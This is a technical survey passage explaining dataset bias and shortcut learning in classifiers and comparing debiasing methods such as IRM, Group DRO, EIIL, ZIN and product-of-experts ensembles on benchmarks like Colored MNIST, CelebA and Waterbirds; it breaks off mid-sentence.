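# Training classifiers to ignore dataset bias without environment labels: methods from 2019 to 2021

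## Dataset bias, and how it is defined and measured

Dataset bias is a pattern in the training data linking the correct label to a feature that often accompanies it but does not define it. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, can learn this pattern instead of the property it is supposed to recognise. It then does well on data that resemble the training set but badly where the pattern does not hold. Debiasing methods try to prevent this, but many need someone to annotate every training example with the unwanted pattern or the source of the data. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published a series of methods that need only a single training set without those annotations.

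In *Just Train Twice* (2021), Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues trained a standard image network to classify celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset as blond or not blond. Its average test accuracy was 95.6%, but accuracy was 99.3% on men who are not blond and 47.2%, slightly below chance, on blond men. The make-up of the training set may explain the gap. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports that it contains 66,874 men who are not blond and 1,387 who are, so predicting "not blond" for every man would be correct for 98% of them.

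### Why ordinary training keeps the shortcut

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. The usual name for this is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). For $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n},$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on input $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example counts the same, and nothing in the formula depends on how the model arrived at its answer. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training set, so a model that gets every one of them wrong loses less than one percentage point of training accuracy.

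Counting the training examples that contradict a shortcut can overstate the evidence against it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). One shortcut is to answer yes whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. The paper reports that a standard training set has 2,158 examples that support this shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation, without giving up the first.

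Training a large network until it makes almost no training errors does not necessarily cure the problem. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), an ERM model trained on CelebA classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every combination of hair colour and gender, but its accuracy on new images was only 41.1% in the worst combination. The model had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that works on new ones. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help much either. Grazing cows stand on grass more or less wherever people photograph them, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argues that such regularities remain even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

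A model does not always learn every pattern in its training data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes an experiment in which classifiers learned four of five planted correlations.

### A formal definition

The definition that fits most of the later methods comes from Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*. They describe each input $x$ by a set of attributes $a_1, \dots, a_k$, which may be latent, meaning that the dataset does not record them. One of these is the target attribute $a_t$, the property that defines the correct label, so that $y = a_t$. The dataset is biased if it meets two conditions:

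- Some other attribute $a_b$, the bias attribute, nearly determines the label in the training data: $H(y \mid a_b) \approx 0$. Here $H$ is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about $y$ that remains for someone who knows $a_b$.
- A decision rule based on $a_b$ exists, and it is not one of the rules that the designer intended.

An example is bias-aligned if the unintended rule classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting if the rule misclassifies it. Nam and colleagues imagine a dataset in which boats are the only objects with water behind them. A boat at sea would be bias-aligned, and a boat on a trailer in a car park bias-conflicting.

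Suppose a training set has 1,000 images of handwritten digits, 100 for each digit from 0 to 9, and each digit is assigned its own colour. At 99% alignment, 990 images have their digit's assigned colour and 10 have another colour. A rule that uses only colour gets 990 images right, or 99%. An unbiased test set of 1,000 images would have ten for each of the 100 combinations of digit and colour. The colour rule would be right on ten of those combinations, or 100 images, so it would score 10%, the same as random guessing. A rule based on shape that was right 97% of the time whatever the colour would score 97% on both sets, but it would make 20 more training errors than the colour rule.

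In this example, knowing the colour cuts the uncertainty about the digit from 3.32 bits to about 0.11, so the entropy condition holds well. It does not hold for CelebA, another dataset used to study bias, where knowing a person's gender cuts the uncertainty about hair colour only from 0.61 bits to 0.52, because most of the women are not blond either. CelebA counts as biased only under a looser definition, such as the one in *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers: an attribute value $a$ and a label $y$ are spuriously correlated if $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$. Nearly every imbalance in real data meets that condition, so *UNMASK* separates the correlations present in a dataset from the subset that a trained model relies on. Nam and colleagues make a related distinction between malignant biases, which lower a model's accuracy on unbiased data, and benign ones, which do not.

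### Environment, bias and group labels

An environment label records where an example came from or the conditions under which it was collected. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of cow photographs from two countries, where the cows are on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from the other. The environment label is the country. It doesn't record the background of any single picture, but it can be used to compare the two countries, between which the link between cows and grass varies while the appearance of cows stays the same.

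A bias label gives the value of the bias attribute for one example, such as "green background". A group label gives both the class and the bias attribute, such as "waterbird on land". Combining an example's class label with its bias label gives its group label. An environment label, such as the country where a photograph was taken, cannot replace the bias label because it does not specify the photograph's background.

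A method that needs no environment labels may still need a good deal of prior knowledge in their place, and that knowledge can be wrong. The method in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) requires a designer who knows what sort of bias to expect and can build a network limited to it, such as one that processes only small patches of an image and so depends on texture. Nam and colleagues assume that the bias attribute is easier to learn than the target attribute. Liu and colleagues drop group labels from the training set but use them on a smaller validation set to tune their method.

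### Four accuracies

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data with the same bias as the training data. Unbiased accuracy is accuracy on data in which the bias attribute and the label are unrelated. If no such data exist, researchers compute accuracy for each combination of class and bias attribute and take the unweighted average. Bias-conflicting accuracy excludes bias-aligned examples. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, $\min_{g} P(f(x) = y \mid g)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction and $g$ ranges over the groups.

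The table compares the colour-only rule with two ERM models from Liu and colleagues. One is the hair-colour model, and the other was trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird.

| Accuracy (%) | In-distribution | Unbiased | Bias-conflicting | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-only rule, 99% alignment | 99.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
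| ERM, Waterbirds | 97.3 | 85.4 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| ERM, CelebA hair colour | 95.6 | 82.7 | 71.2 | 47.2 |

For the two trained models, the unbiased and bias-conflicting figures are unweighted averages of the group accuracies that Liu and colleagues report. The two models differ by less than two points in in-distribution accuracy but by 25 points in worst-group accuracy. In the CelebA row, the bias-conflicting average also hides a large difference between the two groups that are conventionally treated as conflicting. Accuracy is 47.2% for blond men and 95.1% for women who are not blond, the largest group in the training set.

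The average accuracy in the first column depends on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set shows each type of bird on land as often as on water, so it lacks the training set's bias. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. With the group sizes in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), this weighting reproduces the 97.3%. Weighting every test image equally would give about 85.9%, so papers could report either figure as "average accuracy" for the same model.

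A classifier can have high average accuracy and still misclassify almost all of one group. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM training on Waterbirds after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

On the coloured digits, unbiased and bias-conflicting accuracy can each be estimated closely from the other, because one tenth of the unbiased test set is bias-aligned and an ordinary network classifies nearly all of that tenth correctly. At 99% alignment, Nam and colleagues measured 44.8% accuracy on bias-conflicting images, which implies 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 44.8 ≈ 50.3% on the unbiased set, the same figure they report.

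### The recurring test sets

Two of the image sets are artificial, so the experimenter can set the strength of the bias. Colored MNIST adds colour to the handwritten digits of MNIST. In the version used by Nam and colleagues, each digit has its own colour in 95% to 99.5% of the training images, and the unbiased accuracy of ordinary training falls from 77.6% to 35.3% as that share rises. Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the same scheme to small photographs of ten kinds of object, but replaces colour with a type of image damage, such as fog, frost or JPEG compression. It is much harder. In the first of its two versions, the unbiased accuracy of ordinary training falls from 45.2% to 17.9% over the same range.

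The CelebA task has 162,770 training images, with blond hair as the target attribute and gender as the bias attribute. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. Of its 4,795 training images, 95% show a bird on a matching background, and only 56 show a waterbird on land.

MultiNLI is a large set of sentence pairs for natural language inference, each labeled entailment, neutral or contradiction. Its bias attribute is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence, which is correlated with the contradiction label. Liu and colleagues found that ERM does worst on neutral pairs with a negation word, at 67.9% accuracy, compared with 80.4% on the rarest group, entailment pairs with a negation word.

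HANS is a test set for models trained on MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues generated it from templates to test whether models rely on three rules of thumb, including the word-overlap rule described above. The rules give the wrong label for half of the examples. On that half, the four models they tested mostly scored below 10%, where chance is 50%. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

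The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the bias attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets whose test data differ from their training data, covers eight identities. This gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Other papers use four groups, defined by whether the comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. One of them is *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), which still uses Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments as its four benchmarks.

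These sets are not equally good tests. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, measured how much of a task's difficulty comes from the bias. They trained one model with ERM and another with extra weight on small groups, then compared the probabilities that the two assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

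A high $K$ means discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. CelebA scores 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32 and CivilComments 1.00, while MultiNLI scores −0.15. Bell and colleagues also expect the same methods to do best on any two sound benchmarks with similar $K$, but this does not hold for MultiNLI. A gain on MultiNLI is therefore weaker evidence that a method resists shortcuts than a gain on Waterbirds or CelebA.

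The name Colored MNIST covers several different datasets. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, note that some papers use two classes and others ten. The two-class version of Arjovsky and colleagues separates digits 0–4 from 5–9 and flips a quarter of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set, so colour predicts the label better than the digit does during training. ERM scored 17.1% on this test set, far below chance, because colour usually indicates the wrong class there. In the ten-class version of Nam and colleagues, the digit always gives the correct label.

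Even ten-class versions of coloured MNIST differ. Bahng and colleagues colour the background instead of the digit and call the result Biased MNIST. When colour matched the digit's class in 99% of training images, their ordinary network reached 89.1% unbiased accuracy, compared with 50.3% for Nam and colleagues. The two teams also used different networks, so the colouring alone may not explain the gap. Shrestha and colleagues later used the name Biased MNIST for another dataset, which places the digit in a 3 × 3 grid and ties it to seven bias attributes, including its position and the texture. Ordinary training reached 42.0% accuracy on this dataset when each attribute was aligned with the digit in only 70% of training images.

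## How debiasing differs from learning across several environments

Whether a classifier that relies on a bias attribute fails depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Bahng and colleagues distinguish three scenarios. Write $S$ for the target attribute, $B$ for the bias attribute and $Y$ for the label, with "tr" for training data and "te" for test data:

- In-distribution generalisation: $p(S^{tr}, B^{tr}, Y^{tr}) = p(S^{te}, B^{te}, Y^{te})$. Nothing changes, as when someone splits a single dataset at random.
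- Cross-domain generalisation: the two joint distributions differ, and so does the distribution of the bias attribute, $p(B^{tr}) \neq p(B^{te})$. The training photographs show frogs and birds in the wilderness, and the test photographs show both indoors.
- Cross-bias generalisation: $B^{tr}$ and $Y^{tr}$ are dependent and $p(B^{tr}, Y^{tr}) \neq p(B^{te}, Y^{te})$, but $p(B^{tr}) = p(B^{te})$. The training photographs show frogs in swamps and birds against the sky, and the test photographs include frogs against the sky and birds in swamps.

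In the cross-domain example, the background doesn't help the classifier tell the animals apart during training, because both appear in the wilderness. The classifier's problem is that it has never seen an indoor scene. In the cross-bias example, it has seen every background, but the rule "swamp means frog" no longer works, which is the problem debiasing methods address. Real data can combine the two problems, and Bahng and colleagues require $p(B)$ to stay fixed mainly to keep the scenarios separate.

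The type of shift does not determine which labels are available for handling it. In the two-class Colored MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues, about half the images in every environment are red, and only the link between colour and label changes. This is a cross-bias shift, which their method handles using environment labels and a debiasing method has to handle without them.

### Learning from labelled environments

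Multi-environment generalisation starts from data sorted by source. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that ordinary practice discards this information. The original NIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Once the digits are shuffled, nobody can check which patterns held for every writer. Splitting the shuffled data into two random halves doesn't recover the information, since both halves follow the same distribution.

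With the sources known, one can look for features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the representation of an input, meaning the features that a network computes from it. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, write the requirement as

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_2]$$

for every feature value $h$ and every pair of training environments $e_1, e_2$. If the label is 0 or 1, each side is the probability of label 1. Two images with the same features must then be equally likely to have label 1, whichever environments they come from.

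In World A, a simple example, the label is 0 or 1 equally often, and each image has a shape and a colour that each point to one of the two labels. Shape and colour are independent given the label. There are two environments of equal size. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both, while colour agrees 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. If $\Phi$ contains only colour, the share of images with label 1 among those whose colour points to 1 is 90% in one environment and 80% in the other, which violates the constraint. If $\Phi$ contains only shape, the corresponding share is 75% in both, which satisfies it. If $\Phi$ contains both features, the share among images where both point to 1 is 96.4% in one environment and 92.3% in the other, which violates it again. A useless representation that maps every image to the same value also satisfies the constraint, with a share of 50%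 in each environment, so a method also needs a term that rewards accuracy.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Solving this exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment inside the main one. They therefore train with an approximation called IRMv1:

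$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

$\Phi$ is the whole network, which outputs a score for each image. $R^e(\Phi)$ is the average loss in environment $e$. If the environments are equally large, minimising only the sum of these losses is ERM. The scores are multiplied by a dummy number $w$, fixed at 1, and the gradient measures how fast the loss in environment $e$ would change if $w$ moved slightly away from 1. It is zero when making the scores slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the gradient term counts relative to accuracy.

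In World A, a colour-only classifier fitted to the pooled data gives 85% probability to the label that the colour indicates, which corresponds to a score of $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$. With the logistic loss, the gradient in environment $e$ is $1.73 \times (0.85 - p_e)$, where $p_e$ is how often colour agrees with the label there. The gradient is −0.087 in the 90% environment, where more confidence would lower the loss, and +0.087 in the 80% environment, where less confidence would lower it. A shape-only classifier gives 75% probability and is right 75% of the time in both environments, so its gradients are zero. Summed over the environments, the loss is about 0.85 for colour and 1.12 for shape, and the colour classifier's penalty before weighting is 0.015. Of these two classifiers, colour has the lower total at $\lambda = 0$, and shape has the lower total once $\lambda$ exceeds about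 19.

On the two-class Colored MNIST, which has the same percentages, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 17.1% for ERM. A network trained on greyscale images, which cannot use colour, reached 73.0%. IRM's training accuracy was 70.8%, well below ERM's 87.4%, as one would expect from a model that makes little use of the more predictive cue.

Risk extrapolation, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), replaces the gradient penalty with the variance of the average losses across environments. In World A, this variance is zero for a classifier that uses shape but not for one that uses colour. The method can backfire if the labels in one environment are noisier, because then even the right classifier has unequal losses.

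Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) doesn't look for invariance. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; (x, y))\right],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. This requires a group label for every training example, and an environment label is a poor substitute. Suppose the groups in World A are just the two environments. The colour rule is wrong 20% of the time in its worse environment and the shape rule 25% in both, so the objective favours colour. On Colored MNIST, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports 22.3% test accuracy for this version. Now let the groups be the four combinations of label and colour. The colour rule is wrong on every image in two of them, while the shape rule is wrong on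 a quarter of the images in each, and the objective favours shape.

Group labels alone are not enough for a large network either. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so the worst-group objective has little left to improve. With standard training settings, Group DRO's accuracy on the worst CelebA group was 41.1%, the same as ERM's. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, Group DRO reached 88.3% and ERM 25.0%. Group DRO with early stopping reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI.

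### Two worlds with the same pooled data

In World B, the roles are reversed. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. A tomato-ripeness classifier might face this situation, since it should rely on colour and ignore shape, which depends mostly on the variety.

Suppose again that shape and colour are independent given the label within each environment, and that each environment has 1,000 images. The expected counts are:

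| Which features agree with the label | World A, first environment | World A, second environment | World B, first environment | World B, second environment | Pool, either world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 675 | 600 | 680 | 595 | 1,275 |
| Shape only | 75 | 150 | 120 | 105 | 225 |
| Colour only | 225 | 200 | 170 | 255 | 425 |
| Neither | 25 | 50 | 30 | 45 | 75 |

With environment labels, the two worlds are easy to tell apart, because shape's accuracy stays fixed across environments in World A while colour's varies, and the reverse is true in World B. Without the labels, only the last column is available, and it is the same in both worlds. More images would not help, because the proportions would still be identical.

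Relying on the unstable feature greatly lowers accuracy in a new environment where that feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. In World A, the shape rule would score 75% there and the colour rule 10%. In World B, the colour rule would score 85% and the shape rule 10%. The most accurate rule on the pool follows colour when the two features disagree, since colour is right in 425 of those cases and shape in 225. ERM therefore tends towards colour in both worlds, which is right only in World B, while a method that always avoids colour is right only in World A.

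Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) described these two worlds in *ZIN* and also tested them with images. World A is the two-class Colored MNIST. For World B they built a variant called MCOLOR, in which the label follows the colour and the digit's shape is the unreliable cue. In both test environments, the unreliable cue agrees with the label 10% of the time.

| Test accuracy (%) | Environment labels | World A | World B |
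|---|---|---|---|
| ERM given only the stable feature | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |

EIIL, Creager and colleagues' method, infers environments from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained model. It matched IRM in World A but performed very poorly in World B, as one would expect of a method built on the assumption that colour is misleading. Learning from Failure, Nam and colleagues' method, illustrates this less clearly because it was not much better than ERM even in World A. Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well in both worlds.

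### What has to replace the environment labels

Lin and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond these percentages. In their general version, the invariant features $X_v$ are the direct causes of the label and the spurious features $X_s$ are the rest. Whenever the spurious features play some part in a distribution $P(X, Y)$ pooled from several environments, another process could generate exactly the same distribution with different invariant features, including some that were spurious in the first process. The pooled data alone are therefore not enough to determine which process is the true one.

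The theorem allows that debiasing can succeed on a particular dataset, but it implies that any success depends on something besides the pooled distribution. For example, people who label photographs of birds know that they mean the bird and not the water. That knowledge is an extra assumption, and the training procedure can use it only if someone builds it in.

A more promising objection is that real images contain more than two binary features. Colour is simpler than shape, and a network may learn it sooner, which gives a debiasing method a difference to use. This helps only where the simpler feature is also the wrong one, as in World A but not in World B or the tomato example. Using the difference therefore means assuming what kind of bias the data contain.

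A method still has to guess which feature is the bias if it sorts the pooled images into environments itself. Suppose it puts the 1,700 images whose colour agrees with the label in one group and the other 300 in a second. Colour's accuracy is then 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, while shape's is 75% in both, so shape looks stable. If the method sorts by whether shape agrees with the label instead, colour looks stable, because its accuracy is 85% in both groups while shape's is 100% in one and 0% in the other. Both groupings use only the pooled images and their labels, but they lead to opposite conclusions.

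EIIL chooses between such partitions using a reference model. Creager and colleagues prove that if this model relies only on the spurious feature, the partition that most strongly violates the invariance constraint separates examples where that feature agrees with the label from those where it does not. The guarantee therefore depends on the reference model having learned the spurious feature. In *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023), EIIL failed on Colored MNIST when less than 10% of the labels were noisy. Shape then predicted the training labels better than colour did, and ERM alone did well.

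Lin and colleagues propose bringing in outside information instead. Their method, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph, and learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that sorts examples into environments. Under some technical assumptions, it finds the invariant features if two conditions hold:

- $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$ for every partition $\rho$. For someone who already knows the invariant features, knowing the environment must not reduce the uncertainty about the label.
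- For every spurious feature $X_s^k$ there is some partition $\rho$ with $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C$, where $C$ is a positive constant. Some way of sorting by $Z$ must expose each spurious feature as unstable.

Lin and colleagues show that ZIN discards some invariant features if the first condition fails and keeps some spurious ones if the second fails. They also prove that the first condition fails when the partition may depend freely on the label, or on the input and label together. This is why partitioning the pool by shape agreement made a stable feature look unstable.

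How well this works depends on what $Z$ contains. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiling in CelebA images where smiling was correlated with gender. ERM scored 47.6% in its worst test environment, as did ZIN when $Z$ was a single annotated attribute other than gender. ZIN reached 63.5% with four such attributes and 67.3% with seven, including youth, blond hair and eyeglasses. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0%. ZIN therefore closed much of the gap between ERM and IRM without gender labels, but it needed seven other manual annotations per image to do so.

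In another experiment, models classified land cover from satellite data, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% with latitude and longitude as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate variables, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower ZIN score to climate carrying information about the land cover itself, which violates the first condition.

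Most debiasing methods have no such variable and make an assumption about the bias instead. The main options are:

| What replaces the labels | What the designer assumes | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A limited model class | Some restricted type of model can capture the bias but not the target attribute | The restricted model also learns part of the target attribute, or cannot represent the bias |
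| Ease of learning | Networks learn the bias attribute sooner than the target attribute | The target attribute is the easier one, as in World B |
| A known causal structure | The designer knows which factors make up an input, which of them determines the label, and how to vary the others | The list of factors omits the actual bias, or the generated inputs are unrealistic |
| The errors of a reference model | An ordinarily trained model relies on the bias, so its errors pick out bias-conflicting examples | The model also uses the target attribute, or its errors come from noisy labels |

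Bahng and colleagues state the assumption in the first row as two conditions on a set of models $G$. For every joint distribution of bias and input, $G$ must contain a model that approximates $p(B \mid X)$, and no model in $G$ may carry information about the target attribute beyond what the bias attribute gives. They treat these conditions as ideals and accept that a practical $G$ may miss some biases and pick up some of the target attribute. Their small-patch network is a plausible choice for texture bias because a small patch rarely shows an object's whole shape, but it would be useless against a bias in the overall layout of a scene.

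The second and fourth assumptions are closely related, since ordinarily trained models often rely on the bias because it is easier to learn. But a feature may be easy to learn yet too weakly correlated with the label for a fully trained model to depend on it, and that model's errors are then little help in identifying the feature. Under any of the four assumptions, a designer who suspects colour would keep shape in both World A and World B. The designer's suspicion has to be right, and the pooled data cannot confirm it.

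### The limits of environment labels

Environment labels do not guarantee success either, partly because a method may need a great many environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. Each input is a function of invariant features and $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. If the function is linear, the best solution under IRM's exact objective uses only invariant features when $E > d_e$. When $E \leq d_e$, and the environments' mean vectors are linearly independent, some solution that uses environmental features also satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than the invariant solution.

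Unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose two background features each have variance 1, and the label is +1 or −1. Label +1 shifts the features by (3, 1) on average in one environment and by (1, 3) in the other, and label −1 shifts them the opposite way. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum shifts by 4 in both environments, with the same variance. The best classifier on the sum is therefore the same in both, so the sum passes the stability test. In a new environment with shifts of (−1, −1), the sum points to the wrong label, and a classifier using it would be right about 8% of the time. Including that third environment in the training data would have shown that the sum is unstable.

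Three environments are enough when there are two background features. Photographs may have hundreds of background features, yet the five image datasets that *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) uses for comparison have only four or six environments each. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that their linear guarantee needs more environments as the representation grows. Two were often enough in their experiments, and they suspected that some problems do not allow a false invariance. That may be true of Colored MNIST, which has a single bias attribute, but it gives little reason to expect the same of natural images.

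If inputs depend on the underlying features in a non-linear way, the guarantee breaks down further. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that behaves well wherever the training data lie and badly elsewhere. They draw a ball around the centre of each training environment in the space of environmental features. Inside the balls the classifier uses only invariant features, and outside them it uses everything, as ERM would. In their simplified version of the theorem, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

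$$p_\epsilon = \exp\left(-\frac{d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon - 1)^2)}{8}\right),$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. With 100 environmental features and $\epsilon = 2$, this is about four examples in a million. The penalty shrinks with the square of that share, so IRMv1 would barely register the difference. But a test environment far enough from all the training environments lies almost entirely outside the balls, and there the classifier behaves like ERM. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, it is wrong on almost every example.

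This result shows only that IRMv1's objective does not rule out such a classifier; training might not find one. A more basic weakness is that IRMv1 replaces the full invariance constraint with a narrower test, which checks only whether rescaling the scores would help. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that IRMv1 can therefore miss even simple invariances and can generalise worse than ERM.

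Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) posed the best-known empirical challenge in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built DomainBed, a common test suite with nine training algorithms, seven image datasets and three ways of choosing hyperparameters, and trained 45,900 networks. In each test, they held out one environment and trained on the others. They concluded that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the alternatives. On four datasets, it also exceeded the best published averages they had found. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. The gains over published results are partly due to network size, because much of the earlier work on PACS used smaller networks. The comparisons within DomainBed are fairer, since every algorithm had the same networks and tuning budget.

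Later results on DomainBed look similar. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* lists averages over five datasets of 63.3% for ERM, 61.6% for IRM and 60.9% for Group DRO. MLDG, the best of the five baselines it lists, averaged 63.6%. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, the proposed method scored 85.8% on PACS, 0.1 percentage points above ERM.

This evidence applies less directly to debiasing because, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe, in six of their seven datasets the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to labels. A sketch of a dog is still labelled a dog, and the drawing style need not favour one class over another. Those datasets are closer to Bahng and colleagues' cross-domain scenario, and a method designed to drop misleading cues can help less there.

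Colored MNIST is the exception. ERM, IRM and risk extrapolation all scored about 52% on it in DomainBed. Each score is an average over three choices of test environment, so it is not comparable with IRM's earlier 66.9%. The scores also depend on how hyperparameters were chosen, which here meant picking the model that did best on held-out data from the training environments. In World A, the colour rule would score 85% on such data and the shape rule 75%, so this method would favour the biased model even if training had produced a better one.

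## Training in an ensemble with a model of a known bias

The most direct substitute for environment labels is prior knowledge of the bias, which four papers from 2019 rely on. Someone identifies a cue that should not determine the answer and builds a biased model that receives only that cue. The debiased model receives the whole input and trains alongside the biased model, with a loss that depends on their combined prediction. At test time, the debiased model makes predictions alone.

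In visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image, the biased model can be one that receives only the question. Such a model can often answer "What colour is the banana?" correctly because most bananas are yellow. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) report in *RUBi* that a question-only model answers about 44% of the questions in a standard test set correctly. For natural language inference, the biased model might receive only the hypothesis, or only a few measures of how many words the premise and hypothesis share.

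### The product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, combine the two models as a product of experts, an ensemble that multiplies the class probabilities of its members and renormalises them. If the debiased model gives class $j$ of example $i$ the probability $p_{ij}$ and the biased model gives it $b_{ij}$, the ensemble's probability is

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}\, b_{ij}}{\sum_k p_{ik}\, b_{ik}}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \hat{p}_i = \text{softmax}(\log p_i + \log b_i).$$

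They first train the biased model, then train the debiased model to minimise the ensemble's loss, $-\log \hat{p}_{iy}$, where $y$ is the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the debiased model's logit for the correct class (its raw score before the softmax) is $\hat{p}_{iy} - 1$. Under ordinary cross-entropy it would be $p_{iy} - 1$.

Suppose there are three classes, the debiased model still gives each a probability of 1/3, and the biased model outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is −0.1 if class 1 is correct (a bias-aligned example) and −0.95 if class 2 is correct (a bias-conflicting example), which is 9.5 times as large. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient is −0.67 in both cases.

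If a cue for class 1 is right 90% of the time, the gradient on the class 1 logit is −0.1 in 90% of cases and +0.9 in the other 10%, which averages to zero. The cue alone therefore does not push the debiased model towards class 1. Under ordinary training the average is −0.57, a strong push towards the cue.

The formula comes from an independence assumption. Clark and colleagues split an input $x$ into the bias $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$, and assume that the two are independent given the label $c$. Then

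$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\, p(x^b \mid c, x^{-b}) = p(c \mid x^{-b})\, p(x^b \mid c) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\, \frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}.$$

The first and last steps use Bayes' rule, and the middle one uses the assumption. The factor $p(c \mid x^{-b})$ is the classifier they want, but they cannot train it directly, because there is usually no way to remove the bias from the input. So they fit the whole product to the labels, using the biased model for the second factor, which encourages the debiased model to learn the first. They leave out $p(c)$, partly because the classes are about equally common in MultiNLI and partly because they want to remove the influence of common answers in VQA.

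World A from the previous section meets the assumption exactly. With colour right 85% of the time and shape 75%, the product of a colour model and a shape model gives a label that both indicate a probability of

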